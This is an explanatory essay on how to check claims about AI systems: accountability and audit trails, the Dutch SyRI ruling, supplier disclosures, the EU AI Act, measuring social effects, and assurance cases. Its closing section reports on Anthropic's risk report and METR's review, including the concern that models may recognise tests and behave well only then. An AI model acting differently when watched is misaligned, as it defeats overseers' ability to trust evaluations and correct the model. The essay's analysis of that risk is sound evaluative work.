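To check a claim of accountability, someone has to pick real decisions, trace each one to the person responsible, and find out what happens when that person gets one wrong. Accountability is a relationship between people. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper about European government, defines it as one between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a manager. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

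This definition is deliberately narrow because people also use "accountable" as general praise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls the narrow sense a mechanism and the broader one a virtue. An auditor can check whether a mechanism exists, but people disagree about what the virtue requires.

The narrow definition excludes some things that organisations present as accountability. Publishing a model's code is transparency, since nobody in particular has to examine it. Consulting tenants before a launch is participation, since there is no conduct to explain yet. An actor that can face no consequences is only providing information, but the consequences don't have to be formal penalties. An ombudsman who can't fine anyone may still cause an agency serious trouble in parliament.

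Testing a model alone cannot establish accountability. Two agencies could run identical copies of a model, with identical error rates, and only one might have an official who has to answer for the model's mistakes.

### Five things to look for

For an AI system, an auditor can split the claim into five parts:

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would count | How it can exist only on paper |
|---|---|---|
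| A named responsible party | An official who knows they are responsible and can change or stop the system | The official has left, or can't overrule the supplier |
| Records of each decision | An outsider reruns an old case from the records and gets the same result | The log contains the score but not the data or model version behind it |
| A rule fixed in advance | A dated copy that nobody could have altered since | The rule is so vague that any decision fits it, or staff follow a different one |
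| A route of appeal | People use it, and reviewers overturn wrong decisions | Reviewers see only the original score and repeat it |
| Consequences | Back payments, changed rules, penalties that someone actually paid | The law allows fines, but the regulator mostly waits for complaints, as in New York |

If only 2 in 1,000 claimants refused by an agency win an appeal, the agency may be making very few mistakes, or people may have given up on appealing. An auditor can find out which by re-examining a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If a tenth of them are wrong, the appeal route is leaving many mistakes uncorrected.

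### Tracing a refused benefit

Suppose a city refuses Amina's claim for housing benefit because her income is too high, and Amina says it isn't. An auditor works backwards from the letter:

1. The case file shows that a model flagged the claim for undeclared income. A caseworker then added €300 a month to the income Amina had declared, which took her over the limit.
2. The log shows which version of the model the city used and what data it received. The auditor reruns that version on those data and gets the same flag.
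3. The data show where the €300 came from. Amina buys food for her sister, who pays her back every month, and the model counts regular deposits as income.
4. The change history shows that the supplier added the rule about deposits in February and that the city's head of benefits approved it.
5. The head of benefits can explain the rule and has the power to withdraw it.

The auditor has reached someone who can answer for the refusal. If Amina appeals, the city should correct her claim and also look for other people it refused because of the same rule.

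The trail can break at any step. The city may have overwritten the data, or the supplier may have deleted the February version. The caseworker may have barely looked at the file, since someone who signs 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. The head of benefits may have approved a long list of updates without noticing the one about deposits.

One successful trace shows only that tracing is possible. To check the general claim, the auditor should choose cases at random rather than let the city choose them. If 6% of refusals were untraceable, the chance of tracing 50 in a row would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. An auditor who traces all 50 can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 6% of refusals are untraceable.

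### Proving that nobody changed the rule

The trace relies on the city's own records, and anyone with the right access can rewrite an ordinary log. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes how to make such changes detectable. The goal is procedural regularity, which means everyone goes through the same procedure and nobody designed it to disadvantage a particular person.

Their main tool is the cryptographic commitment, a digital version of a sealed envelope. Amina's city could use it like this:

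1. Before it takes any claims, the city feeds the file containing its rule, together with a long random key, into a function that returns a short code. It publishes the code in a newspaper. The code doesn't reveal the rule, and finding a different file that fits the same code is practically impossible.
2. For each claim, the city publishes similar codes for the claimant's data and for the decision.
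3. If Amina appeals, the city gives the court the rule, the data, the decision and the keys. The court recalculates the codes and compares them with the published ones. It then runs the rule on the data to see whether it produces the decision.

A decision has so few possible values that, without the random key, anyone could calculate the codes for "approved" and "refused" and see which one the city had published. The city could also add a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone could check, that the decision follows from the rule and the data.

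Kroll and colleagues apply the same idea to random choices. Suppose the city picks claimants at random for home visits. An official with a grudge could rerun the program until a particular name came up. The list would still look random, and reading the code wouldn't reveal the reruns. The program can instead derive all its random choices from one starting number, the seed. If the seed combines a number the city committed to earlier with one it can't control, such as the result of a public dice roll, an inspector can replay the draw.

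A city could still seal nonsense in the envelope, or refuse to open it. The court would then know that the city had misbehaved but not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could punish the city and assume the worst about the missing contents.

Even a perfect set of commitments shows only that the city followed its stated procedure. The city could commit to a rule that doubles the risk score of everyone born abroad, apply it consistently, and pass every check. The method wouldn't help Amina much either, because the city would have sealed the rule about deposits along with everything else.

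### The court that could not check SyRI

In a Dutch case, the government would not explain its system even to judges. The system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), linked records from different agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, and government analysts examined the cases that scored above a cut-off. They could then file a risk report, which marked someone as worth investigating.

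Civil-rights groups and a trade union sued the State. They described SyRI as an untargeted dragnet, while the State described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) said it was "unable to assess the correctness of the position of the State" because the State had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators. The State argued that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew them. It also told the judges that an inspectorate had validated the models, but did not show them how.

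The court identified other gaps. The law didn't require anyone to tell people that they were the subject of a risk report, although they could ask to see the register. The judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against such a report. No independent body reviewed a whole project before it started. A steering group gave advice, but its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights and therefore had no binding effect.

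The State lost largely because nobody outside it could check its claims about SyRI. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was an important enough purpose, and they did not find that SyRI was inaccurate or had discriminated against anyone. But they saw a risk of bias against poor people and migrants, especially as the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and they couldn't tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk.

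The government's worry about gaming was reasonable, and Kroll and colleagues also think that some rules should stay secret. But this is a much better reason to keep the indicators from the public than from a court. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, the government had also refused to give the indicators to parliament.

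The government didn't appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the ruling's direct legal effects limited, because it covers only SyRI. A court might approve a similar system if the government explained it better.

### What suppliers tell public buyers

Many public agencies buy their AI systems, so they can explain a decision only if the supplier has explained the system to them. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) examined how well suppliers do this. It studied the FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for suppliers on topics such as training data, performance and oversight.

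The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 to 3, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion.

Suppliers were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, for answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a measure. One supplier claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". No supplier reported results on publicly available test data.

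The interviews help explain the gaps. Suppliers feared that competitors could get their answers through public-records requests. Some had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data it was trained on. Others treated their FactSheets as advertising, which is understandable because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable register. The coalition mainly checks that the answers are complete, not that they are accurate.

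A low score shows that the document lacks information, not that the product is bad. The FactSheets were also voluntary, so suppliers might disclose more, or less, under a legal duty. Kuehnert and colleagues, who volunteered with the coalition during the study, recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation. This fits Bovens's definition well, because a FactSheet becomes part of an accountability relationship once the buyer can ask follow-up questions and refuse to sign the contract if the answers are poor.

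### Certificates and the EU's AI Act

Agencies that can't judge a supplier's answers often rely on certificates instead, including those for ISO standards. The main ISO standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to control its AI. Certificates come from independent certification bodies, often private companies, not from ISO. These bodies audit the organisation, usually issue a certificate for three years, and return each year for a smaller check.

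A certificate is fairly good evidence that the organisation has assigned responsibilities and has a process for assessing risks. It doesn't show that any particular model is accurate or fair, or that a refused claimant can appeal. It also covers only the activities listed in its scope, which may not include the product on sale.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment of each high-risk system before it is sold, to establish that it meets the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data quality, automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy. For most stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring and public benefits, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

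Some systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. These include many medical devices, and biometric systems whose providers haven't fully applied the official standards. A benefits model usually doesn't need one, so its CE mark is the provider's own statement. Regulators can still demand the documents behind that statement and penalise the provider if it is false.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Authorities will presume that a provider who follows these standards meets the corresponding requirements.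 A supplier who now advertises a hiring tool as meeting the Act's high-risk requirements is measuring it against duties that aren't yet binding.

### Should auditors inspect procedures or results?

The best argument for inspecting procedures is that an auditor can do it before anyone gets hurt. An auditor who read the change history in February could have questioned the rule about deposits before the city refused Amina. Results can take much longer to appear, as they did at DUO.

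An auditor can test a system directly or check the evidence from the company's own tests. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) compare these approaches in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* and base their procedures on the second. The researchers, who were all affiliated with an audit firm, argue that checking the company's evidence is more efficient for large companies with internal audit teams, and that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge how rigorous those tests were. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

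The main objection is that people can focus so much on procedures that they stop asking about results. The hospital algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need could have had a named owner, complete logs and a route of appeal, and it would still have passed over sicker Black patients. Few of them would have appealed against a score they didn't know existed. An impact assessment has the same weakness if staff file it and change nothing. Lam and colleagues also cite the accounting scholar Michael Power's "regress of mistrust", in which people shift their trust from the organisation to its auditors, who then need auditing themselves.

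The objection is strongest when an organisation uses good procedures as proof of fairness. For a claim of accountability, the procedures are much of what the auditor needs to check, provided people use them. But a forum also needs results to judge. Without the pilot results, the Amsterdam alderman who stopped the welfare model would have had much less reason to intervene.

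## Can a system's effects on society be checked?

Researchers can check some of a system's effects on society, mostly short-term ones, but only if they can compare the people it reached with similar people it didn't. Claims such as "our assistant brings people together" or "this tool creates jobs" are harder to check than claims about any other trust property, because they depend on what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe.

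A comparison group can stand in for the world without the system, but a good one is hard to find. People who never use a system can still feel its effects. A job seeker who writes her own applications may lose out to one who sends 200 a day with a chatbot, so her experience doesn't show what the job market was like before chatbots. Some effects also take years to appear. If AI tutors weaken children's writing, employers may notice only long after schools have replaced those tutors with newer ones. And a popular system eventually has few non-users left to compare against. Those who remain have usually chosen not to use it, and probably differ from everyone else in other ways too.

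### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call feedback. Suppose a city inspects 100 restaurants a year, and 10% of restaurants break the hygiene rules in both of its districts, East and West. In the first year it splits the inspections equally and happens to find six violations in East and four in West. After that, it divides each year's inspections in proportion to what it found the year before:

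| Year | Inspections in East | Inspections in West | Violations found in East | Violations found in West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 6 | 4 |

Chance explains only the first year's result. After that, a 10% violation rate produces six violations from 60 inspections in East and four from 40 in the other district. The records therefore keep matching the prediction that East will have 60% of the violations, even though the districts are identical. If the city instead sent 80 of its 100 inspections to the district with more recorded violations, it would find eight there and two in the other, so East would appear to have four times as many violations.

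Dividing violations by inspections gives 10% in both districts and exposes the mistake. But this works only if inspectors choose restaurants at random within each district, and most start with the places they suspect. Setting aside some inspections for random visits solves this, as Amsterdam planned to do with its welfare checks.

Feedback can also make a useful prediction look wrong. If the extra visits lead East's restaurants to clean up and their violation rate falls to 5%, the city will find three violations in East and four in West. Its records will then make it look as if the city sent its inspectors to the wrong place.

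In a 2016 simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, to police records of drug crime in Oakland. The program would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested both groups used drugs about equally. The simulation doesn't show what officers would have done with the predictions.

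### Are AI companions making young people lonely?

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

This pattern could appear even if AI had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely for other reasons. Half of the lonely ones try an AI companion, as do a quarter of the rest, which makes 150 lonely users and 175 users who aren't lonely. Then 46% of users are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. In this example, loneliness leads people to AI. AI use could also cause loneliness, or something else, such as moving to a new town, could cause both. Gallup's researchers say their findings can't distinguish between these explanations.

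A company could misuse the same survey to reassure people by citing the roughly 93% of respondents who had at least one strong in-person friendship. That figure doesn't show that AI is harmless either, because nobody knows what it would have been without AI.

### Letting chance decide

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to use a system or go without it, so their loneliness can't influence which group they join. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites.

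Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to roughly the 46th. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person, while their working time and emotional state did not change measurably. Since 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, the researchers suspect that it replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe.

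A trial like this can isolate the effect of AI use only if the groups don't differ in other ways. In this one, 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Participants also knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80, compared with less than $6 for the control group. Either fact could have influenced their answers about loneliness.

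The trial doesn't settle the question about Gallup's respondents, who were younger and often wanted company from AI. It also doesn't show what would happen if everyone gave up AI, because the participants' friends could keep using it. However, Zhao and colleagues' design should remain possible as AI spreads, because it only requires users who are willing to stop. Trials that introduce people to AI need non-users, who are becoming scarce.

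To measure effects on people outside a programme, researchers can randomise whole communities. In a French trial of job-search help, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young job seekers offered help across 235 local labour markets. Those with help found stable jobs more often, but partly at the expense of those without it. An ordinary trial would have overstated the programme's benefit, because the programme made the comparison group do worse. The same could happen in a trial of an AI tool that writes job applications.

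### When researchers can't randomise

Many organisations introduce a system in stages, so researchers can compare people who already have it with people who are still waiting. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond did this with more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. According to Fortune, hourly productivity rose by 14% on average. Novices gained far more than experienced agents. The main assumption is that the order in which agents got the assistant was unrelated to how their performance would have changed without it. If managers had started with teams that were already improving, researchers would have wrongly attributed that improvement to the assistant. The comparison also ends once everyone has the tool, so it can't reveal effects that take longer to appear.

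In a natural experiment, an outside event determines who has access. At the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data-protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, assuming that nothing else changed in Italy at the same time. Their first analysis covered more than 8,000 programmers and found that Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. A later version covered more than 36,000 and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Both analyses studied the same event, so the choice of data and measures clearly had a large effect on the results. Italians also made more use of tools to get around the block, which makes the comparison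 less reliable.

A before-and-after comparison with controls, also called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. If sales rise by 30% in a country that gets a new tool and by 10% in similar countries without it, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. This assumes that sales would have grown at the same rate everywhere without the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this design when eBay introduced machine translation for Spanish-speaking buyers in Latin America. Fortune reports that exports rose by 17.5%, which is the figure in the 2018 working paper, but the figure in the 2019 journal version is 10.9%.

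### Did chatbots shrink call centres?

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, uses a similar comparison. Revelio, a workforce data company, found that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no year-on-year falls since 2009.

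On its own, this shows only that the decline came after chatbots arrived. A comparison with other office jobs gives better evidence. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs before ChatGPT, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing. This makes a general economic slump an unlikely explanation. But something else may have affected call centres in particular, such as companies cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic, or customers moving to ordinary apps. Other office workers use AI too, which may have affected their numbers as well. If it reduced them, the comparison understates AI's effect on call centres.

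The Philippines, a major centre for this work, seems to be an exception. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. That figure includes more than call centres. Growth there also doesn't rule out job losses from AI elsewhere, since better language tools may help companies move work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that language technology makes it easier to trade labour across borders.

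The harm people suffer from losing their jobs depends on what work they find next, so even a firm estimate of lost jobs would not measure it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, 10.8% of the call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

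### Impact assessments as forecasts

Organisations often have to judge a system's effects before anyone can measure them. They can do this in an impact assessment, a written forecast of who the system will affect and how. The standard ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) gives guidance on when to assess a system, what to document, and how to connect the assessment with the organisation's risk management. It covers effects on individuals, groups and society, including effects from foreseeable uses that the developers didn't intend.

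Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, a short online guide, lists six things the assessment must contain. For the housing association's debt-advice model, they might look like this:

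1. The process: advisers phone the tenants whom the model flags.
2. The period and frequency of use: every month for two years.
3. The people likely to be affected: all tenants, including those the model misses.
4. The specific risks: tenants who speak little English don't get help.
5. Human oversight: a manager reviews a sample of cases each month.
6. The response if something goes wrong: tenants can complain, and the association can stop using the model.

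This is useful preparation, but nobody could later score it as right or wrong. The association would have to write a forecast that can be checked, such as "at least 70% of flagged tenants who speak little English will get advice within a month". Article 27 requires organisations to update an assessment when one of its elements changes, but the update need not compare forecasts with outcomes.

In 1991 Ralf Buckley compared the testable, quantified predictions in Australian environmental impact statements with what happened. Their average accuracy was 44%, on a scale where 100% means predicted and actual impacts were equal, and it was lower when impacts turned out worse than predicted. Assessments under Article 27 of the EU AI Act can't have a record of accuracy yet, because the duty to carry them out doesn't apply until December 2027. To build one, regulators would need to keep the original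 forecasts and have someone other than the forecasters measure the results.

### Who evaluates social impact?

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published later, mostly by outsiders. It scores each source on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A source scores 0 on a topic if it reports no evaluation and 3 if it gives enough detail for readers to understand the result.

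Developers' average score was 0.77 and outsiders' was 2.64. Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers searched for outside studies on each topic, so the ones they found had usually evaluated something, whereas developers scored 0 for every topic they ignored. The scores measure how much detail a source gives, not how good the evaluation was.

Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only developers know how much energy a training run used or what they paid their data workers. Just 8% of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour. Environmental reporting declined sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and one developer told the researchers that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". The trend for bias is less clear. Reports on models released in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 0.32 for bias, but those on models from the next quarter averaged 1.09.

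Reuel and colleagues mostly counted evaluations of models. They excluded effects on inequality, employment and the concentration of authority because these depend on how people use a model. A developer with a perfect score might therefore have no evidence about how its model affects society.

### What NIST has tested

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) moves closer to real use by adding human testers. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The tasks were to discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan meals and plan trips. Each task was a proxy for a more serious risk. For example, an application that reveals the end of a series might also reveal private information.

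NIST (2025) tested the applications with fixed prompts, with people trying to make them break their rules, and with people using them normally. Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires. The published example scores are on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. One meal planner scored 6.30 on fixed prompts and 2.80 in normal use, while a TV application scored 2.29 on fixed prompts and 4.29 in normal use. The three kinds of test use partly different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who relied on fixed prompts could have overestimated or underestimated the risk in normal use.

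The pilot measured conversations and intentions, not effects on society. Testers said how likely they were to cook the meal, but the pilot didn't track whether they cooked it or whether anyone had an allergic reaction. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

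### Should anyone wait for proof?

One view is that nobody should make claims about a system's social impact until someone has measured it. Companies can easily pick a number that suits them, and the call-centre and loneliness figures show that critics can too. If a regulator banned AI companions because of the Gallup survey, and it turned out that loneliness leads teenagers to use companions rather than the reverse, lonely teenagers would lose something that some of them may find helpful.

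The opposing view is that waiting for proof lets harm continue. In 1980 David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma: people can't foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and by the time they see the effects, the technology is hard to change. A demand for proof also favours companies that have already launched a system, especially if they hold the data others would need to prove harm.

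The first view is more convincing when applied to claims. A company that advertises a benefit to society should be able to show a measured effect, and so should a critic who says that a system has caused harm. The second view is more convincing for decisions, because a hospital or regulator can reasonably restrict a system on weaker evidence if the possible harm is serious and the restriction is easy to reverse. For example, the hospital that used predicted costs to choose patients for extra care didn't need a ten-year trial before changing the label that the system was trained to predict.

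Organisations can also avoid part of the choice by introducing a system in stages, in random order. The housing association could start with a randomly chosen half of its estates and, after a year, compare evictions and debts there with those in the other half. If the results were bad, it could stop before the other half got the model. It has to plan this before the launch, because once every estate has the model, there is no group without it for comparison.

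## How can partial evidence be combined into one argument?

An organisation can combine partial evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The person writing the case states the main claim, splits it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to the smallest ones and explains why the evidence supports them. A good case also lists the doubts that would defeat each step if they proved correct, so a critic can point to the step that fails.

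### From oil platforms to software

Assurance cases began as safety cases, in industries where one accident can kill many people. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators set out in writing why each platform was safe, and British regulations of 1992 required them to do so.

A missing step is easy to overlook in a long document, so engineers also draw the argument as a diagram. Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation in the 1990s. It puts each claim in a rectangle, the strategy for splitting up a claim in a parallelogram, and each piece of evidence in a circle. A diamond under a claim means nobody has supported it yet.

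Engineers call doubts about an argument defeaters. Suppose an operator claims that a platform's fire pumps will start in a fire, because they started in every test. Someone might doubt the evidence (a technician filled in the log without running the tests) or the claim itself (a pump failed last week). The evidence may also be correct but fail to support the claim. On Piper Alpha, the pumps didn't start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual control to protect divers in the water, so good results from tests in automatic mode would have been irrelevant.

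### A case for a housing tool

Suppose a city has a tool that ranks applicants for social housing by their risk of becoming homeless within six months. The city claims that the tool is "fair enough for use in this city for one year". It defines this to mean that, among single applicants who would become homeless, the shares of men and women who get priority differ by at most 5 percentage points.

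The limits on place and time are part of the claim, because other cities have different applicants and rents change. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) uses a similar idea from self-driving cars called the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a system is meant to work in.

The city's case has four branches:

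| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The gap stays within 5 points across the expected range of applicants | A proof, using a population model that the developers fitted to past records | Next year's applicants may not match the model |
| The gap was within 5 points for real applicants | An outside audit of last year's applications, in which the tool would have given priority to 80% of the men and 80% of the women who became homeless | Staff may not follow the ranking |
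| The tool works when staff use it | A six-month trial in randomly chosen housing offices, in which homelessness fell about equally among men and women | Staff may have been more careful during the trial |
| The people affected accept the rankings | A panel of 24 applicants, who read 60 old case files and found 54 of the rankings reasonable | People in the worst situations may not have been able to attend |

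The branches partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The proof covers kinds of applicant that the auditor never saw, and the audit tests the tool on real people rather than a mathematical population. The trial includes the staff, and the panel can say whether the rankings make sense to people who know what applying is like. If four such different methods all give good results, the city might reasonably feel confident.

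### Four results, one label

But all four methods use the same label. The city records people as homeless when they enter a shelter, and many people who lose their homes sleep on a friend's sofa instead. Suppose women do this more often than men:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Became homeless | 200 | 200 |
| Entered a shelter | 180 | 100 |
| Given priority, among those who entered a shelter | 144 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
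| Given priority, among the others | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Given priority, among all who became homeless | 148 (74%) | 100 (50%) |

None of the four checks can detect the real gap of 24 points. The developers fitted their population model to shelter records, the auditor used the same records, and the trial counted people entering shelters. The panel's case files listed one woman as "not homeless" even though she had spent four months on her sister's sofa, so her low ranking looked right.

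A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an unfair tool has a 20% chance of passing any one check. If the checks are independent, its chance of passing all four is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the label hides the unfairness from every check. The chance of passing all four becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.101

or about 1 in 10. More checks with the same label can never bring this below 10%.

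A written case makes the problem easier to find, because its author should state the assumption behind each link. All four branches assume that shelter records capture homelessness equally well for men and women. Once the city states this as a claim, it can look for evidence that doesn't come from shelters. It could phone a random sample of low-ranked applicants and ask where they have been sleeping. It could also ask the panel about the records, since people who have slept on sofas would probably spot the gap immediately.

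### Cases for fairness and ethics

Researchers have extended safety cases to ethical claims. In 2023 Christopher Burr and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London published a method called ethical assurance. The same year, Zoe Porter and colleagues at York published a reusable argument pattern based on principles from medical ethics, such as doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy.

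Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, bring the two groups together. They object that most work on fairness reduces it to a statistic, considers only the people a model makes predictions about, and leaves the check until just before or after launch. Their method, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, comes with an open-source tool for building cases and a map of fairness questions for each stage of a project, from planning to retirement. The evidence can include non-numerical records, such as meeting minutes, which could support a claim that patients helped to define the problem.

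Kaas and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Some of the model's developers also co-wrote the paper, and they are frank about how they made their choices. The developers used four common types of model because others had used them for diabetes. They measured performance with their software package's default metrics, which measure how often the model is right overall, not whether it works equally well for different patients. When a patient's record lacked a value such as body mass index, they filled in the average from other patients. Kaas and colleagues don't claim that any of these choices were unfair, but an assurance case would have to justify them. For example, if one group of patients had more missing values, using averages could make the model less accurate for that group.

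The map also covers fairness to doctors. A hospital might expect doctors to monitor the model on top of their normal work, or blame a doctor who overruled it and turned out to be wrong. A statistic about patients would reveal neither problem.

The paper is a demonstration, with no completed case and no evidence that the method made care fairer.

### A prototype for outside assessors

Someone other than the developer could also gather the evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, January 2026) presents a prototype for this. It uses "assurance" in the accounting sense, which means examining both an organisation's results and how it produces them, so the method doesn't produce a diagram of claims.

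It has four parts. A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage, and an interview protocol provides questions for everyone from leaders to the people affected. A maturity matrix grades each aspect of the project from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the process and its outcome. A report template turns these grades into an overall grade and recommendations. The lowest overall grade is for inadequate access, so an organisation can't get a good grade by refusing to provide evidence.

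The researchers tried the method on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents, and the large private firm that owned it had already abandoned it. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on it, one of whom said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people about it, including three staff members who would use it. One of them wanted to know how the model would affect people but had no way to find out.

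They also interviewed six experts in auditing and governance, who mostly found the method sound and usable. But one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance.

These tests show that the interviews can uncover problems. The tests hardly cover the half of the method that grades outcomes, because the researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. The researchers also didn't interview anyone who needed housing. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say they can't show that the method improves systems. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, provided part of the funding.

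### When the conclusion is right but the argument is weak

Some AI companies now write similar arguments about catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions on their own. A fuller version followed in August 2026. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the new version is 186 pages long and raises the company's rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

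Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much of the structure of an assurance case. The part on misalignment (models acting on goals their developers didn't intend) contains eight main claims. One is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across all situations without the company knowing. Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the company trained the current models, and tests of those models.

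These four lines of evidence may share a weakness, as in the housing example. If models can tell when someone is testing them and behave well only then, both the current test results and the experience with earlier models could be too favorable. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, saying that awareness of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. They wrote the review for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because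 of safeguards or training.

A conclusion can be true even if nobody has demonstrated it. If the city phones its low-ranked applicants and finds that men and women use shelters equally often, then its tool was fair all along, but the city was right by luck. Whether a conclusion was demonstrated matters most for the next decision. A model's limited abilities are reassuring only until a more capable model arrives. And if a method would rate the risk "low" even when it was high, another "low" rating next year will not be evidence that the risk is low.

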